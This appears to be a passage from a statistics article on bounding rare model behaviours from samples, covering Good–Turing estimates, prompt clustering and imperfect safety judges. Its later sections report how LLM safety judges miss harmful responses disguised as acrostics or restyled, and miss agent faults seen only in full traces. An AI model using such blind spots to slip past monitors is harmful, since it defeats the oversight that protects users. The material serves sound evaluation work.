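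Sometimes no group of kinds has a total probability near ε, and then far fewer samples are enough. With two equally likely responses, the missing mass after the first draw is a half until the other response appears, and then zero. Six samples make it zero with more than 95% probability, although the general formula for two kinds gives 439.

### The same problem in learning theory

The argument over 2ᵏ sets is a case of a basic theorem about machine learning, the field that the term PAC comes from. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) defines what it means for a program to learn a concept from examples. The program receives random examples of the concept and produces a rule for recognising it. The rule must never accept something that does not belong, but it may reject a small fraction of the things that do. The program may also fail altogether with a small probability. Valiant used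 one number, h, for both tolerances, so 1/h takes the place of both ε and δ as used here, and he remarked that two separate numbers would be more precise.

A tester who reads samples can be treated as a learner of this kind. The concept is the set of responses the model can produce, each sample is an example of it, and the tester's hypothesis is the set of responses seen so far. The hypothesis contains nothing the model cannot produce, so its error is the probability that the next response is one the tester has not seen, which is the missing mass.

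Valiant discusses almost the same problem, with marbles in an urn. If every marble is a different type, a small sample reveals little about the rest. If there are only S types, one can calculate how many draws will probably find types that make up all but 1% of the marbles. Valiant's argument counts discoveries instead of sets. As long as the undiscovered types make up at least 1% of the urn, each draw has at least a 1% chance of finding a new one, and this can happen at most S times, so 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough. For 20 types, 1% missing mass and 99% confidence (h = 100), that is 4,921 draws, while the sum over sets gives 1,847.

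The general theorem covers any learner that picks a rule from a finite collection H and never contradicts its examples. Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, proves that

n ≥ (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

examples are enough, where |H| is the number of rules in the collection. A rule with an error above ε agrees with all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the union bound takes care of all such rules together. For a tester with k kinds, the possible rules are the 2ᵏ sets of kinds that might have been seen, and the theorem gives the formula already derived.

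Three years later, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth connected this theorem to simplicity in *Occam's razor* (1987). There are few short descriptions, so a learner that always finds a short rule consistent with its examples is in effect choosing from a small collection. If a rule takes b bits to write down, b replaces k in the formula. Memorising the examples does not produce a short rule. The chapter *Occam's Razor*, from Kearns and Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, points out that a learner can always store its examples in a table and answer "no" to everything else, but that nobody would expect such a table to predict anything.

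The tester's rule is a table of this kind, and whether it is useful depends on how much the samples repeat. With a million possible responses, identifying each one takes 20 bits, and recording how many are on the list takes another 20. If 299 samples are all different, the list takes 6,000 bits, and the resulting limit on the missing mass is about 1,390%, which rules nothing out because it is above 100%. More samples don't help if each one is new, because each adds another 20 bits. But if 10,000 samples contain only five different responses, the list takes 120 bits and the missing mass is below 0.9% at 95% confidence. The tester could not have known this limit in advance, since it depends on how repetitive the responses turn out to be.

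### Naming a behaviour before or after the test

The one-behaviour formula assumes that the tester chose the behaviour independently of the samples. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this kind of requirement the rule of predesignation. In *Reasoning from Samples*, he showed why it is necessary by taking five names from fixed pages of a biographical index. Birth years were known for four of the people, and three of those years ended in zero. Someone who chose that trait after seeing the sample could infer that about three-quarters of all eminent people were born in years ending in zero. If final digits are random, the chance that at least three of four years end in zero is only about one in 270. But the chance that at least three end in the same digit, whichever digit it is, is one in 27, and the final digit is only one of many traits Peirce could have noticed.

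A tester makes a similar mistake by reading 299 responses, noticing that none contains an invented legal citation, and reporting a bound of 1% on invented citations. The bound would be valid if the tester had planned to check for them before reading the responses. If the tester instead looked through a catalogue of a thousand bad behaviours for one that was absent, any of the thousand could have been chosen. To allow for this, the tester divides δ by a thousand. The bound from 299 samples then rises from 1% to about 3.3%, and the tester needs about 990 samples to bring it back to 1%.

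A long list needs no such correction if the tester fixes it in advance and nothing on it appears. If the list has fifty behaviours, "any of the fifty" counts as one behaviour, so after 299 clean samples the usual limit of 1% applies to all fifty together. The limit is the same for five items or five million, as long as the detector can recognise them all.

The one-behaviour formula no longer works if some items appear and the tester wants a bound on the rest, because which behaviours remain now depends on the samples. Suppose each of the fifty has a probability of 1% and no response shows two of them. After 299 samples, on average about 2.5 of the fifty are still absent, with a total probability of 2.5%, but the formula would put that total below 1%. A bound that holds for every possible set of absent behaviours must cover 2⁵⁰ sets, which takes 3,766 samples. If the tester decides beforehand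 to state a bound only when at most one of the fifty appears, there are just 51 possible sets, and 693 samples are enough.

The extreme case is to define the behaviour as "everything that did not appear". Every sample is clean by that definition, so a clean sample is no evidence that the behaviour is rare. In the model with a million equally likely responses, the formula would give an upper limit of 1% for a set whose true probability is at least 99.97%.

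The tester can solve the problem by drawing a second sample, because once the contents of the first are listed, "anything not on this list" is a named behaviour for the second. With the model that gives a stock sentence 90% of the time and otherwise one of a million rare answers, the tester lists what appeared in 1,000 samples, then draws 299 more and finds that about 30 are not on the list. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives an upper bound of about 13% on the missing mass, whose true value is just under 10%. If all 299 had been on the list, the bound would have been 1%, with no assumption about the number of kinds. The proof that no sample size works for every model still holds, because nobody can promise in advance that the second sample will contain nothing new.

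## What do responses seen once reveal about responses never seen?

A tester can estimate how much of a model's output a sample missed without drawing a second sample. If one response is removed from the sample and nothing among the rest matches it, that response would have been new to a tester who had drawn only the others. This happens exactly when the response is a singleton, a kind that appears once in the sample. The share of singletons in the sample therefore estimates the missing mass, which is the chance that the next response will be new.

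The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953. It came out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues recount in *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), so statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose a tester asks a model twenty times to suggest a pet for a small flat. The model suggests a cat nine times, a hamster five times, a goldfish three times, and a gecko, a tortoise and a budgerigar once each. If each response is compared with the other nineteen, only the gecko, the tortoise and the budgerigar would have been new. That is three of the twenty responses, so the estimated missing mass is 3/20, or 15%.

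The tester can compute this estimate without knowing how many kinds exist. For the model that gives a stock sentence 90% of the time and otherwise one of a million rare answers, 1,000 samples contain about 100 singletons, so the estimate is 10%. The true missing mass is just under 10%.

### Why the estimate is slightly too high on average

A kind with probability pᵢ appears exactly once in n samples with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, since it can turn up on any of the n draws and must be absent from the others. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

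E[singletons / n] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The expected missing mass after n samples is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected value of the estimate is the same sum with exponent n − 1, because the method compares each response with only n − 1 others. On average, the estimate therefore equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 samples.

Subtracting one sum from the other leaves Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1/n times the expected total probability of the kinds seen exactly once. That total cannot exceed one, so on average the estimate is too high by between zero and 1/n. For 10,000 samples, that is at most 0.01 percentage points.

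For a particular sample the error can be much larger. Suppose a model has two equally likely responses and is sampled twice. Half the time the draws match, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero, although the unseen response has a probability of 50%. The other half of the time they differ, so both are singletons and the estimate is 100%, although no response is missing. The average estimate is 50% and the average missing mass is 25%, which differ by well under 1/n, but every individual estimate is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

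### How far one estimate can be from the truth

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply Good–Turing to training data. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, many other birthdays are probably absent altogether, and the model can only guess them. They therefore expect a model fresh from this training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their appendix gives a limit on the estimate's error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

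|missing mass − singletons / n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

The first term is the bias, which David McAllester and Robert Schapire proved in 2000 to be at most 1/n. The second term allows for chance. McAllester and Luis Ortiz showed in 2003 that a sample's missing mass is unlikely to be far from its average, whatever the distribution. The singleton share is also unlikely to be far from its average, because changing one response in the sample changes the share by at most 2/n.

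For 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.051. Even if the sample contains no singletons, the tester can conclude only that the missing mass is at most 5.1%. A named behaviour that is absent from the same sample has a probability below 0.03%, a limit about 170 times lower. The error term shrinks with the square root of n, so reducing it to 1 percentage point takes about 257,000 samples, and reducing it to 0.03 percentage points takes about 285 million.

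Later bounds are tighter when the sample is repetitive. Anna Ben-Hamou, Stéphane Boucheron and Mesrob Ohannessian derived one in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014). To simplify the mathematics, they let the sample size vary randomly around n. If K is the number of different kinds in the sample, then

missing mass ≤ singletons / n + (√(6K ln(1/δ)) + 5 ln(1/δ)) / n

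This and a matching lower limit both hold with probability at least 1 − 4δ, so 95% confidence requires a δ of 0.0125. For 10,000 samples, the allowance above the singleton share is as follows:

| Different kinds seen in 10,000 samples | Allowance in the 2014 bound | Allowance in the older bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 percentage points | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

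The newer bound is better unless about nine-tenths of the responses differ from one another. But even if the sample contains only one kind of response, the allowance is 0.27 percentage points, nine times the limit for a named behaviour. Yari Saeed Khanloo (2014), in *Novel Deviation Bounds for Mixture of Independent Bernoulli Variables*, also uses the variance and improves on McAllester and Ortiz for small deviations in large samples. Tighter bounds are probably possible. Mourtada describes a case with d kinds where the missing mass is typically no more than about 1/n, while a related bound by Ben-Hamou and colleagues is √d times as large.

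A tester who only wants an upper limit can do better by listing the kinds in the first 5,000 responses and then counting how many of the other 5,000 are of kinds not on the list. If none are, the missing mass is below 0.06% at 95% confidence, only twice the limit for a named behaviour. If 500 are, the limit is about 10.7%. These limits are for what the first half missed, but they also hold for the whole sample, which cannot have missed more. Most of the gap between 5.1% and 0.03% therefore comes from the method of proof rather than from any real difficulty in bounding an unseen total after sampling.

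### When the missing mass is very small

These limits all concern the difference between the estimate and the true missing mass. When the missing mass is tiny, the ratio between the two may matter more, because a busy service would give a hundred times as many unfamiliar responses with a missing mass of one in 1,000 as with one in 100,000.

Mossel and Ohannessian's impossibility theorem is about this ratio. Good–Turing fails by this standard when, for example, each kind is half as probable as the one before. After about 1,000 draws the missing mass averages 0.14%, but roughly 19% of the time there are no singletons, so the estimate is zero even though infinitely many kinds remain unseen. The error is negligible in absolute terms but is 100% of the missing mass. Drawing more doesn't help, since the chance of finding no singletons stays at about 19%.

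A small difference is also a weak standard for very large samples. Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out that always estimating zero would eventually meet it too, because the missing mass of any fixed distribution shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

Good–Turing does get the ratio right for heavy-tailed distributions, in which probabilities fall off slowly and rare kinds keep turning up. Mossel and Ohannessian attribute its failure on lighter tails to a limit on what anyone can learn from samples rather than to a flaw in the method. To do better, a tester has to assume something about the shape of the distribution.

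The sample gives some idea of how accurate the ratio is. In the random-sample-size model that Ben-Hamou and colleagues use, the variance of the error is the expected number of singletons plus twice the expected number of doubletons (kinds seen exactly twice), all divided by n². If there are no doubletons, the typical error is therefore about a tenth of the estimate with 100 singletons and about half with four.

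### Right on average, too low half the time

Software testers use the same estimate to decide whether a program is ready for release. In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas treat each report from a test user as a sample and each distinct defect as a kind. The singleton share estimates the chance that the next user will encounter a defect nobody has reported.

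They describe this figure as a conservative upper bound. Some singletons are ordinary defects that happened to come up only once, and the method counts them all as evidence of unseen ones, so it errs on the high side. But it does so only on average, as the calculation of the bias showed. Their own simulation makes the difference clear. It has 20 equally likely defects:

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was at least as high as the truth |
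|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

With 25 reports, the estimate is too low almost half the time, whereas a 95% upper confidence bound would be too low at most 5% of the time.

The 89% in the third row comes almost entirely from samples that missed nothing. About 89% of samples of 100 reports contain all 20 defects, and for those any estimate would be high enough. When a defect is missing, the true figure is at least 5%. The estimate reaches 5% only if there are at least five singletons, and the average number is 0.6. The estimate is therefore too low in almost every sample that has missed a defect.

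A confidence bound must include an allowance for chance, which is large with so few reports. At 25 reports, Kalai and colleagues' error term is above 100%.

The estimate had already been used in software for fuzzing, in which one program feeds another random inputs to try to make it fail. According to Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, the computer scientist Marcel Böhme modelled fuzzing as the discovery of species. Böhme used the singleton share to bound the risk that a fuzzing campaign has missed a bug, and so to decide when to stop it. That risk applies to the inputs the fuzzer generates. A bug that random inputs almost never trigger may be on a screen that every customer opens, so Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas count encounters by users instead.

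Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also consider bugs that users can't reach until developers fix another bug in front of them. They argue that such bugs need no separate allowance, because anyone who would reach the hidden bug would encounter the one in front first. This works while the front bug is unseen. If users have already reported the front bug and developers fix it, users can then reach any bugs behind it, and the old reports contain no evidence about those. The researchers therefore present the estimate as a snapshot of the software's current state, and the developer recalculates it as new reports arrive.

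### What counts as the same response

To count singletons, a tester has to decide when two responses are the same. Suppose that the twenty pet suggestions all used different wording. The tester can count exact strings, or the animal suggested, or the broad class of animal, with 14 mammals, three fish, two reptiles and one bird:

| Responses are the same if they share | Kinds seen | Singletons | Estimated missing mass |
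|---|---|---|---|
| Their exact wording | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| The animal suggested | 6 | 3 | 15% |
| The class of animal | 4 | 1 | 5% |

All three estimates are legitimate, but each uses a different definition of "new". The next response will almost certainly be a sentence the tester has not read before. It has perhaps a 15% chance of naming a new animal and a 5% chance of naming a new class of animal. Merging kinds never raises the missing mass, because a response that is new in the broad sense is also new in the narrow one. But under the last row's definition, a venomous snake would not count as new if the tester had already seen another reptile.

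Responses do not always fall into separate groups, because the first may resemble the second and the second the third, while the first and third have little in common. One can still take out each response in turn and count those that resemble none of the others. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues show in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) that this leave-one-out approach works for any event that the sample defines, as long as removing one response rarely changes the event much.

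That condition holds here. Removing a response from the sample adds to the unfamiliar territory only what resembled that response and no other sampled response. The regions added by removing different responses do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most one and average at most 1/n. This keeps the bias within 1/n, as before.

*Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) studies a related quantity, the chance that the next response resembles something seen exactly k times, where k is at least one. Yi proves that overlapping groups increase the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. The guarantee is loose for moderate samples. With 10,000 samples, it allows a root-mean-square error of about 4.9 percentage points in estimating the chance that the next response resembles something seen exactly once.

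#### Counting meanings to detect wrong answers

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) starts from semantic entropy, which researchers have used to judge when a language model is unsure. It measures how widely a model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. A model that gives a different answer each time is more likely to be making things up. To save money, researchers typically calculate the entropy from about ten answers. If the frequencies of the meanings follow Zipf's law, a common pattern, ten answers will on average miss at least one whenever there are more than four meanings, and the calculated entropy will be too low.

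McCabe and colleagues correct for this by estimating the total number of meanings. From k meanings in n answers, Good–Turing suggests a total of

kn / (n − singletons)

For the pets, this is 6 × 20/17, or about seven animals. If every answer is a singleton, the formula divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate based on how strongly each answer implies the others.

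They tested the correction with four models of up to nine billion parameters on four sets of questions, comparing estimates from ten answers with a reference value from 100. The correction had the lowest error of the three entropy estimators in all 16 combinations of model and question set. On a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.66–2.06, depending on the model, to 0.72–0.82. The estimated number of meanings, used by itself, tied for first with a more complicated method among ten ways of flagging wrong answers. However, the reference value has the same weakness as the estimates, since 100 answers can also miss meanings.

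The estimate also depends on how answers are grouped. If the program that compares them treats two wordings of one meaning as different, it creates false singletons and inflates the estimate. McCabe and colleagues note that this could cancel or even reverse the bias they set out to correct.

#### Deciding when to admit that the answer may be missing

Noorani and colleagues, who add an "Everything Else" label when the right answer may be among the unseen ones, also count meanings. They use a small language model to check whether two answers are equivalent, and estimate the missing mass from the share of singletons. They estimate how much one more sample would reduce it as 2 × doubletons / n². Kind i has probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ of first appearing in the next sample, which would reduce the missing mass by pᵢ, so the expected reduction is Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. When pᵢ is small, a kind's chance of appearing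 exactly twice in n samples is roughly proportional to its term in this sum, so doubletons can estimate the reduction much as singletons estimate the missing mass.

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with two others at the same average number of samples per question. On 300 school mathematics problems, with a target of including the right answer 95% of the time, their method needed the label for 16% of the questions, against 70% and 61% for the others. On a task about geometric shapes, with a target of 60%, it needed the label for 7%, against 40% and 38%. The other methods were not designed to use the label, so Noorani and colleagues added it to make the comparison possible.

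With so few samples per question, the error bounds for Good–Turing are too wide to be useful. The 95% guarantee comes instead from calibrating the method on questions with known answers, so it still holds when the estimate of the missing mass is bad, though the answer sets become less informative.

#### Situations with too little data

A tester may also worry about kinds that have appeared only a few times. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures the total probability of situations that occur fewer than a chosen number of times in a dataset. When that number is one, this is the missing mass.

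They applied it to motion sensors worn on the body. A public dataset of 1,533 five-second recordings contains 14 activities, such as walking. Distinguishing the tilt of the sensor as well gives 44 situations, and adding the intensity of movement gives 78. The blind-spot mass rises with each refinement, although the recordings are the same. It reached about 95% for another sensor dataset, with a still finer division and a threshold of five. It was also about 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

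Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence of a general property of deployed machine learning. The evidence is weak because the result depends on how finely they divided the data into situations. If every recording counted as its own situation, the figure would be 100%.

For these numbers, Pal and colleagues also used each situation's share of the data as its probability, rather than a Good–Turing estimate, although they present the measure as a Good–Turing framework. This makes the probability of anything unseen zero. The general Good–Turing formula estimates the total probability of situations seen exactly r times as (r + 1) × (number of situations seen r + 1 times) / n. Adding this up for r from zero to four estimates the probability of situations seen fewer than five times, and the result equals the share of the data in situations with five or fewer records. Pal and colleagues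 counted only situations with fewer than five records, so the Good–Turing figure would be at least as high as theirs.

Good–Turing is less suited to dividing this total among individual kinds. Han and colleagues prove that the usual version is not the best possible for that task, and their own method consistently outperformed it on English text and US census data.

### Why the number of unseen kinds is harder to estimate

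*The Statistical Compass* (2026) separates two questions about a sample of animals: how many species remain unseen, and what their combined probability is. Singletons, the species seen exactly once, provide much of the information needed to answer the second question, but not the first.

In the earlier example of a model with a stock sentence and a million rare answers, the tester has seen 101 kinds after 1,000 samples, 100 of them once. If the rare 10% were spread over a hundred million answers instead, the sample would almost certainly look the same. The missing mass would still be about 10%, but there would be a hundred times as many unseen kinds. The tester cannot calculate from the sample which of the two models produced it. The formula that McCabe and colleagues start from gives 101 × 1,000/900, or about 112 kinds, in both cases, because it assumes in effect that all kinds are equally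 likely, which is false here.

A sample can still support a lower limit. Anne Chao showed in 1984 that the number of unseen kinds is, on average, at least about

singletons² / (2 × doubletons)

There is no corresponding upper limit, because even a tiny amount of unseen probability could be split among any number of kinds. The formula also fails when there are no doubletons, as in the pets example.

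The best-known example is Shakespeare's vocabulary, which Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted studied in 1976. His known works total 884,647 words. They contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. The singleton share is only 1.6%, so about one word in 60 at the start of a newly discovered work of the same kind would not appear in the known works. Yet Chao's formula implies that Shakespeare knew at least 24,000 further words, and Efron and Thisted put the minimum at about 35,000.

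They could say more about a narrower question, one the statistician Ronald Fisher had asked about butterflies, of how many new kinds a further period of collecting would bring. For a second body of work as long as the first, they predicted about 11,430 new words. A different method, by Ben-Hamou and colleagues, gives nearly the same answer. If word probabilities fall off as a power of rank, the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length. The share of different words that appear only once, here 0.456, estimates the exponent. Doubling the text then multiplies the number of different words by 2 to the power 0.456, which adds about 11,700.

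Such predictions become less reliable the further they extend beyond the data. In 2016 Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu found estimators that work for a further sample up to about log n times as large as the first, where n is the size of the first sample. They also proved that no method can go substantially further without assumptions about the distribution. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about nine, so a tester with 10,000 responses might predict how many new kinds would appear in several times as many further responses, but not in a billion.

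## What must be true of the sampling and the detector?

So far we have assumed that the responses are independent draws and that the detector makes no mistakes. Real tests rarely satisfy both conditions, and the effect ranges from a slightly weaker bound to no bound at all.

### Many responses, few prompts

Testers are more likely to write 100 prompts and draw 100 responses to each than to send one prompt 10,000 times. If all 10,000 responses are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003 on the probability of the behaviour. The meaning of that bound depends on which prompts the tester cares about.

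If the tester cares only about those 100 prompts, 0.0003 is a valid bound on their average rate. For a given average, a clean sample is most likely when all the prompts have the same rate, so a bound that holds when the rates are equal also holds when they differ. An average of 0.0003 is still consistent with one prompt having a rate of 3% and the other 99 having a rate of zero.

Usually, though, the 100 prompts stand in for a much larger population. Let p now vary from prompt to prompt. A prompt with probability p gives r clean responses with probability (1 − p)ʳ. Averaging this over the population gives E[(1 − p)ʳ], and if the tester picks m prompts independently, all of them come out clean with probability

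P(clean sample) = (E[(1 − p)ʳ])ᵐ

If p is the same for every prompt, this is the earlier formula with n = mr. But suppose a share q of prompts always produce the behaviour and the rest never do. Then (1 − p)ʳ is zero for the affected prompts and one for the others, so its average is 1 − q. The chance of a clean sample is therefore (1 − q)ᵐ, which does not depend on r, the number of responses per prompt. With 100 prompts, the 95% bound on q is about 3%, whether the tester draws one response to each prompt or many.

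Between these extremes, 100 clean responses to each of 100 prompts give the following bounds:

| How often an affected prompt produces the behaviour | Upper bound on the share of affected prompts | Upper bound on the average rate over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% of the time | 3.0% | 0.30% |
| 1% of the time | 4.7% | 0.047% |
| 0.1% of the time | 31% | 0.031% |

The tester doesn't know which row applies. A bound of about 3/m on the average rate holds for any population of prompts, because (1 − p)ʳ is never more than 1 − p. To get a bound of 0.0003 without assuming which row applies, the tester can send 10,000 different prompts once each. Repeated responses are useful when the question is about one particular prompt, or when new prompts are expensive to write.

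The same thing happens when a tester estimates an average score instead of bounding a rare event. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) splits the variance of the estimate into two parts:

(μ − μ² − σ²) / (mr) + σ² / m

Here μ is the average success rate and σ² is the variance of the success rate between prompts. Drawing more responses to each prompt shrinks only the first part.

Vets have long dealt with this problem, because disease clusters in herds much as bad responses cluster in prompts. Kopacka, in *FFD*, gives an example with 15,000 herds, where a trading partner wants proof that at most 0.2% are infected. In an infected herd, 20% of the animals carry the disease and the test catches 90% of those, so a sampled animal tests positive with probability 18%. Testing seven animals from a large infected herd therefore reveals the infection about 75% of the time. Kopacka requires at least a 70% chance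 of detecting the infection in an infected herd, and the vets must then visit 2,036 herds. If they could check each visited herd perfectly, they would still need to visit about 1,420.

Prompts can also form clusters. If a tester writes ten requests and rewords each one ten times, the 100 prompts may give little more information than ten would. If the rewordings of a request either all produce the behaviour or all fail to, the bound rises from 3% to 26%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) handles grouped questions with a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate and has another parameter for how much those rates differ.

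### Responses that share more than a prompt

*Beyond Averages* (2026) used language models to simulate shoppers. It paired 52 shopper profiles with 12 promotions and sampled each pair five times, for 3,120 responses per model and set-up. In some set-ups, the model first wrote a piece of reasoning for each shopper in each run, and the researchers pasted it into the prompts for all 12 promotions. This kept the shopper consistent, as the study intended, but it meant there were only 260 pieces of reasoning. If a behaviour depended entirely on the reasoning, 3,120 responses without that behaviour would count as only 260 independent samples, and the upper bound on its probability would be 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Asking for several answers in one conversation also makes the samples dependent, since each answer becomes part of the context for the next.

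Caching can produce exact copies. Inspect, the testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has an optional cache that returns a stored response when it receives an identical request, for up to a week by default. Inspect treats each repetition of a prompt as a different request, so 100 repetitions in one test still give 100 separate responses. But if the tester reruns the test the next day with the cache on, Inspect returns the same 100 responses, and pooling the two runs would count each one twice. Prompt caching, which OpenAI offers, doesn't cause this problem, because it saves intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and the model still generates a new response.

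A tester who uses a company's online service may not be sampling from one distribution. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) analysed 12,000 responses about new uses for plastic bottles. Differences between responses by the same model to the same prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the variance. Some of that may come from server load or changes in the version being served, and these effects cannot be separated from ordinary sampling variation in the data.

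### Cases the detector misses

Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the fraction of true cases that it flags. If it never raises a false alarm, it flags a response with probability ps, so a sample comes out clean with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is then the earlier one divided by s, or about

3 / (ns)

To bound a behaviour's probability at 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 samples with no detections if the detector is perfect, 332 if it catches 90% of occurrences, and 598 if it catches 50%.

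Veterinary statisticians use this formula to show that a country is free from a disease. *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) extended the earlier sample-size calculations to imperfect tests. In a review of methods for showing that cattle are free from an infection, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) give the chance of finding at least one case as 1 − (1 − p\*Se)ⁿ. Se is the test's sensitivity, and p\*, which corresponds to ε, is the "design prevalence", the lowest prevalence the survey is meant to detect.

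Dividing by s is correct only if s is the detector's sensitivity on the model under test. *SCARCE* (2026), which makes the same correction, notes that it is exact only when sensitivity is constant across the population. Suppose a detector always catches the open form of a behaviour and never catches the disguised form. On a set of known cases that are 95% open, s is 0.95. If safety training has taught a model to avoid the open form, the cases it still produces may all be disguised. In that case s is zero, and the detector will miss all of them, however large n is.

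Language models used as judges have blind spots of this kind. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese text and found that all seven missed most unsafe responses written as acrostics, in which the message is hidden in the layout of the lines. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the responses, and the share of harmful ones that a judge missed rose by as much as 24 percentage points. When they altered the responses to fool the judges, some judges classified every harmful one as safe. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges that had done well on ordinary data performed close to random guessing on responses to adversarial prompts and on responses from models they had not been validated on.

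A judge's sensitivity also depends on what the tester shows it. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted 200 faults in records of an AI agent's work, none of which changed the agent's final reply. A judge given only the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It received exactly the same text for the faultless versions and would have flagged those just as often, so its real sensitivity to the faults was zero. A judge built on the same model but given every step flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 faultless ones.

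#### When the sensitivity is itself an estimate

The tester has to estimate s from known cases, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the detector catches 18 of 20. To keep 95% confidence overall, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error for s and 2.5% for the clean sample. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit on s is then 68%, and the bound on p becomes 3.69/n divided by 0.68, or 5.4/n. If the detector catches 50 of 50, the lower limit is 93% and the bound is 4.0/n. A few dozen known cases are therefore enough to keep this uncertainty from raising the bound much, provided that they resemble the cases the model would produce.

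It is difficult to measure a detector's sensitivity to a behaviour nobody has seen. One approach is to plant examples. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted errors into correct records of 162 clinical tasks and measured how well judges could tell the two versions apart. (Its confidence intervals treat all versions of a task as one group, since they are not independent.) But real errors may look different from planted ones. Meletis and colleagues describe the same weakness in disease surveys, where the sensitivities are often experts' best guesses. A wrong guess may never be discovered, because any sensitivity below 100% allows for missed infections.

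People also make mistakes when they label the known cases. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the tester therefore measures how often the judge agrees with the person, not how often it is right. A tester who knows the person's error rates can correct for this, but the correction assumes that the person and the judge make their mistakes independently. If both overlook the same disguised form of the behaviour, the judge's measured sensitivity can be 100%, and the correction will not reveal the problem.

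### Responses the detector flags by mistake

Let f be the false-alarm rate, the fraction of harmless responses that the detector flags. The probability that it flags a response is then

ps + (1 − p)f

*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* (Michael, Smith and colleagues, 2018) discusses surveys in which tests can miss infections and can also come back positive when nobody is infected. If the false-positive rate f is 1%, a perfectly safe model would get through 299 samples without a flag only 5% of the time.

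If the tester counts every flag as a real case, the upper bound stays valid but may be far too high. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a judge with a human annotator. On responses by agents with access to stored memories, the judge raised 112 false alarms and missed only two true cases, so the study presents its violation rates as upper bounds.

A better method is to have someone check each flagged response. According to Meletis and colleagues, disease surveys usually assume no false alarms because vets follow up every positive test until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. However, *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US animal health agency APHIS, warns that a procedure with almost no false alarms will also miss more true cases, so the sample size must depend on the sensitivity of the whole procedure. If a judge catches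 95% of true cases and the person checking its flags recognises 90% of those, s is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

The tester can also leave the flags unchecked and correct for them statistically. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the terms used here, it is

p = (share of responses flagged − f) / (s − f)

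Lee and colleagues' interval for this estimate allows for uncertainty in s, f and the flagged share. Sending more responses to the judge reduces only the uncertainty in the flagged share. In one of their examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and it accepts 30% of the answers in the test. Narrowing the interval to less than 10 percentage points then requires about 200 human-labelled examples, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

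Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same relationship to certify that p is below a limit α. They test whether the flagged share is below f + (s − f)α, with a margin for uncertainty in s and f. They prove that this works better than using the human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) narrows the uncertainty by assuming that s and f lie within known ranges. This helps most when human labels are scarce, but it introduces a small bias.

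For rare behaviour, checking the flagged responses works better than correcting statistically for the judge's errors. Suppose s is 0.9, f is 5%, and the limit is 1%. The judge will flag 5.85% of responses from a model at the limit and 5% from a perfectly safe one, so the tester must detect a difference of 0.85 percentage points. If the tester estimates f from 200 harmless responses, the standard error of that estimate alone is 1.5 points. Under Feng and colleagues' rule, the tester would need about 1,750 harmless responses to give the perfectly safe model an even chance of passing, even if the judge could grade an unlimited number of the model's responses. If someone checks the flagged responses and recognises every true case, 332 responses are enough, and only about 17 of them will be false alarms.

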